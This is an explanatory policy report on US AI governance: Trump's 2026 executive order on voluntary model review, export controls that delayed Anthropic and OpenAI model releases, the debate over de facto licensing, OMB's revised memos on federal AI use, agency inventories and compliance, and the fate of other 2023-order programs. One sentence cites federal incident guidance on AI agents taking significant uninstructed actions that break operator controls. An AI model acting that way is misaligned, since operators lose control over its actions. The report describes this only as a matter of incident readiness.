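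Reports differ on whether an earlier draft of the order, which Trump declined to sign on May 21, made review compulsory. The Next Web reported that it would have required a 90-day review before release. The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the final order, and its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the draft as allowing the government up to 90 days of access. BGR found only one other notable difference, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also calls the draft "nearly identical" to the final order. Review was probably voluntary in the draft too, because a change from compulsory to voluntary would have been the most important difference between the two texts, and BGR is unlikely to have missed it.

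The new order is narrower than Biden's. It asks companies to cooperate instead of requiring them to report, and its test covers only cyber abilities, one of several dangers the 2023 order addressed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes Biden's approach as voluntary too, but this omits the reporting requirement.

The 2026 order goes further in one respect, though, because its test measures what a model can do, while Biden's thresholds were based on computing power. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this "a sturdier foundation for model review" than the 2023 order, and one that a compulsory system could later use.

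Several AI developers made further voluntary commitments on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. A federal task force that Trump created to coordinate AI policy, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), has begun to set deadlines under the accord. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments concern how companies check themselves, unlike section 4.2, which required them to report to the government.

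Another set of guidelines, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), does ask companies to share information. It recommends ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. But a company would make that report after something had gone wrong, while section 4.2 had asked for information in advance.

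### Voluntary review or licensing in practice?

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The left-leaning think tank argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It considers Biden's requirements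 small by comparison.

Writers elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of OpenAI's limited release that the order had really set up involuntary approval of new models. In October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

The order itself disclaims licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose a compulsory permit under it, because it cites no statute that could support one. That argument holds for the order, but the Commerce Department did not need the order to act against Anthropic. Export-control law separately lets the government require a license for certain exports. Although that law was written to control what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, a ban on foreign users can also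 end access for Americans if a company can't easily separate the two groups.

The June order created a voluntary scheme, and within weeks the government had shown two developers that refusing a request could harm them. "Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what happened to Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, but it's less certain that it fits every model since. A licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal, but in June Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a developer must do to release a model without delay, or whether the government treats all developers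 alike.

In January 2025, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, predicted that companies would resist AI safety institutes. He was mostly wrong about the institutes themselves. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026, before the export controls gave them an obvious reason to fear refusing. But companies did object to longer or firmer reviews, which officials could use to delay a release. BGR reported that some industry officials wanted to cut the draft order's 90 days to 14. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

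## Agencies' own use of AI and the order's other programs

The Trump administration replaced the 2023 order's rules for agencies' own use of AI within three months of the revocation but kept most of their requirements. The order's other products had more mixed outcomes, and officials rewrote or withdrew some that still had a sound legal basis.

### Two memos for two

In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set out how agencies should manage the AI they use. That September, OMB (2024) issued a second memo, M-24-18, on how agencies should buy AI. Section 5(b) of Executive Order 14179 gave OMB until March 24, 2025, to revise both memos.

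OMB issued the replacements ten days late, on April 3. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), or M-25-21, covers agencies' use of AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), or M-25-22, covers their purchases of it. The White House (2025) quoted an official in the announcement who blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

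OMB still had to write a memo on agencies' use of AI after the revocation, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required one and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated the instruction. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that OMB released a 26-page draft of the first memo two days after Biden signed the 2023 order, so its staff must have started earlier. The 2025 memo cites the same two statutes, along with two of Trump's orders in place of Biden's.

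The two memos on using AI compare as follows.

| Subject | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need extra safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Exempting a use that is on the list of presumed cases | Only the chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see it |
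| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Required, with a plan to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Required; the agency should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of whoever accepts the risk; no such balancing test |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review "where feasible" |
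| Human oversight | Required | Required |
| Appeals | Human review, where practicable | Human review, when appropriate |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Not required |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required where practicable | Not required, except in some pilots |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
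| Chief AI officer | Required at every agency | Required at every agency |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |

Both memos require an agency to stop using a covered system if it can't meet the minimum practices. They also allow waivers on the same grounds, in almost the same words. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. Each purchasing memo requires contracts to comply with the safeguards in the corresponding memo on use.

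Friedler and Selbst conclude that the new memo's most striking feature is its continuity with the 2024 version. Friedler contributed to that version while working in the Biden White House, so she has some interest in finding that it lasted, but the texts support this conclusion. The definition of AI is unchanged, and largely the same systems need safeguards.

Some of the cuts are harder to interpret. The new memo is about a third shorter, down from roughly 14,700 words to 9,700, and merging two categories into one made some passages redundant. Redundancy doesn't explain the loss of the notice and opt-out requirements, which were separate and weren't replaced.

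It is harder to say whether the discrimination clauses survived. Under the 2024 memo, agencies had to measure whether a system worked worse for some demographic groups, and to reduce harmful bias even where it was legal. Under the 2025 memo, they are to look for effects that may violate privacy, civil rights or civil liberties laws, and the memo omits the words "equity" and "bias". Friedler and Selbst think the change was deliberate, because those two words were removed and the focus narrowed to discrimination that is already illegal. They add that the narrowing does more harm because Trump has since rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects without anyone intending it. Algorithms mostly discriminate in this way, because developers seldom design a model to treat people differently by race.

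OMB also removed election systems and many education uses, such as cheating-detection software, from the list of presumed cases. An admissions tool could still count as high-impact because the general definition covers access to education, but the agency would have to decide that itself.

Some of the loosening is procedural. Agencies that had missed Biden's December 2024 deadline got another 16 months to document their compliance. The pilot exemption is also new. The 2024 memo exempted controlled testing and evaluating products before purchase, but expressly barred agencies from using that exemption in real-world conditions except where the memo specifically allowed it.

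### A benefit claim under both memos

Suppose a disability benefits agency uses a model to score claims, and its staff reject some claims mainly because of their low scores. Both memos would cover the system because its output is "a principal basis" for a decision about access to a government benefit.

The 2024 memo would have required the agency to examine the data behind the model, test the model on realistic claims, and check whether it made more mistakes for some groups than others. The agency would also have had to consult the people affected and have someone outside the project review the results. Once the system was running, the agency would have had to tell rejected claimants about the AI's part in the decision, give them a way to contest it and, where practicable, let claimants choose a human decision from the start.

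Under the 2025 memo, the agency must still test the model, assess its impact, get an independent review, train its staff and watch for problems. A rejected claimant should still have access to human review. But the agency doesn't have to say that it used AI or let claimants opt out. It could also try the system on a limited number of claims first, without meeting every requirement.

Losing the notice also makes the appeal less useful. Other laws generally require agencies to tell people that they have been refused a benefit and how to appeal, but a claimant who doesn't know about the score has no reason to challenge it. Claimants also can't sue to enforce either memo, because both state that they create no rights for the public.

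If the model only summarized medical records for an examiner who then read the whole file, the agency could argue that the model's output was not a principal basis for the decision. None of the minimum practices would then apply. Biden's memo used the same test, but the Trump administration has started to take advantage of this gap. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The 2025 memo presumes that AI used in hiring and pre-employment screening is high-impact, so the advice depends on treating the AI's contribution as minor.

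### Why the inventories continued

Agencies have also kept publishing annual lists of how they use AI. Trump first required these inventories in Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which Biden never revoked. Congress put the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act two years later. OMB under Biden added questions about risks to rights and safety, and the revocation could have ended those questions but not the inventories.

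Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 the year before. That is a 105% increase, but the 1,757 figure may be an early count that left out late submissions. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 uses for 2024, which would make the increase 69%.

NASA accounts for a surprising share of the growth in reported AI uses. The agency reported 425 uses, a rise of roughly 2,260%, which means it listed about 18 in 2024. When FedScoop asked whether the government-wide growth came from better reporting or from new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." Growth was also fast under Biden. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported uses at 11 agencies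 rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

Only about half of the uses in the latest inventory (1,818) had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial reconstruction of the data, counts 445 high-impact uses, or 12% of the total. Agencies decided that another 110 systems were not high-impact, although they fell into a category presumed to be. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, nearly half.

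### How far agencies complied

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their answers against their inventories.

Veterans Affairs had the most to do. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its single high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

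Some agencies complied by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, which seems reasonable for a general office assistant. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system, while its one deployed high-impact use still didn't meet all the requirements. Waivers were rare, and the one the Energy Department reported was, oddly, for a system it did not consider high-impact.

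The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop. Health and Human Services has more active AI uses than any other agency. Homeland Security runs Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

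These results are from April, and some of the late agencies may have caught up since. But neither memo sets a penalty for an agency that keeps using a system it should have stopped using, so compliance depends largely on whether OMB pushes agencies to comply.

### Did Biden's order continue Trump's policy?

Cameron Kerry, a technology policy scholar at Brookings, has argued that Biden's order resembled the AI orders from Trump's first term. If so, that would help explain why Trump's officials kept so much of the system they inherited. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* likewise traces the 2025 memos to two first-term orders that set out risk-based principles and required inventories.

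Much of the policy on agencies' own use of AI predates Biden's order. Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in 2020, listed nine principles, including accuracy, security, transparency and regular monitoring, and told OMB to write policy to carry them out. The council of chief AI officers now has the job of advancing those principles. Some of the people are the same, too. Lynne Parker worked on AI policy in Trump's first White House and in Biden's, and was back under Trump when OMB issued its new AI memos in 2025.

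Some of what lasted came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 Biden White House paper, rather than from the 2020 order. Friedler and Selbst show that the 2024 memo took many of its safeguards from the Blueprint and that its section on testing reuses whole sentences. Testing, appeals, notice and opt-outs all came through the Blueprint. Testing and appeals survived, but OMB dropped notice and opt-outs. Trump's officials seem to have kept the practices that help an agency check whether a system works and cut those that gave individuals more say, whichever President had introduced them.

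Kerry's argument is weaker for the rest of the 2023 order. None of Trump's first-term AI orders required private developers to report on their models, and that was the requirement his second administration dropped on its first day.

### Programs beyond the memos

The 2023 order also led to research programs, guidance for businesses and a memorandum on national security. Each outcome below is current as of the official step dated in the last column, so those still under revision may have changed since.

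| Deliverable | Authority apart from the 2023 order | Outcome | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot | The National Science Foundation's own powers; a 2020 law had set up a task force to plan the resource | In force, with a permanent operation planned | July 2025 |
| Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | Conditions on federal research funding | Trump ordered a revision or replacement | May 2025 |
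| Health department rule on algorithms in health records | Health technology laws of 2009 and 2016 | In force, but the department proposed removing its AI disclosures | December 2025 |
| Patent Office guidance on AI-assisted inventions | Patent law | Replaced | November 2025 |
| Labor Department guidance on federal contractors' use of AI in hiring | Mainly Executive Order 11246 of 1965 | Ended; Trump revoked the 1965 order | January 2025 |
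| Housing department guidance on tenant screening | Fair Housing Act | Ended; the department withdrew it | September 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI | The President's own powers | Probably replaced | June 2026 |

The DNA framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check their orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025, Trump gave his science office 90 days to revise or replace it, and the deadline passed that August without a new version. He still supported screening, which his AI Action Plan called for in July 2025.

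The national security memorandum of October 2024 had its own review under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14148, but the White House does not appear to have published the resulting recommendations, which were due in early March 2025. Trump issued his own memo in June 2026. It calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting advanced models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It's unclear whether Trump formally rescinded Biden's memorandum, which addressed many of the same subjects.

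### A health rule that outlived the order

The health department proposed its rule on algorithms in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the order, and published the final version in January 2024. The rule applies to electronic health record software that developers submit for federal certification. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

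Some of this software includes predictive models, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The rule requires developers to give users access to 31 kinds of information about each model they supply, including its purpose, its training data, and its results in tests of accuracy and fairness. A doctor could learn from this, for example, that nobody had tested the model on children.

Because the rule rests on health technology statutes, the department needed a new rulemaking to remove the requirements. The rule therefore stayed in force for most of a year after the revocation without an official having to defend it. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping the AI disclosures as part of a much larger cut to its certification rules. The statutes don't prevent a repeal, because they let the department set standards for certified software but don't require this one.

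### Patent guidance that the office rewrote

Under American law, only a human can be an inventor. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, confirmed this in 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*, after a computer scientist tried to name an AI system as the inventor on two patent applications. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when an AI system does part of the work.

In its February 2024 guidance, which the 2023 order had requested, the Patent Office used a test that courts apply to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. The test was whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. Just giving an AI system a problem to solve was not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be.

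In November 2025, the office replaced that guidance. It reasoned that the test for joint inventors compares the contributions of several people, so the test does not apply when one person works with an AI system. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the traditional test of whether the person conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

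Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it suggests one that works. In 2024, the examiner would have asked whether the chemist's prompts, or later changes to the molecule, were a significant contribution. Now the question is whether the chemist conceived the molecule. This could be harder to satisfy if the complete idea first appeared in the system's output, even though the new approach sounds friendlier to inventors.

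Congress had not changed patent law between the two versions and no court had required a revision, so the patent office could have kept the first version. The office presented the change as a correction of its legal reasoning, but its new leadership was free to prefer a simpler test. The guidance doesn't bind courts, which could still reject either approach.

The Labor and housing departments' guidance ended for different reasons. Labor's advice to federal contractors rested mainly on a 1965 order against employment discrimination, which Trump revoked the day after he revoked Biden's order. The housing department's guidance rested on the Fair Housing Act, which is still in force, but the department withdrew the guidance anyway. Landlords who use software to screen tenants must still obey the act, but they no longer have the department's explanation of how it applies.
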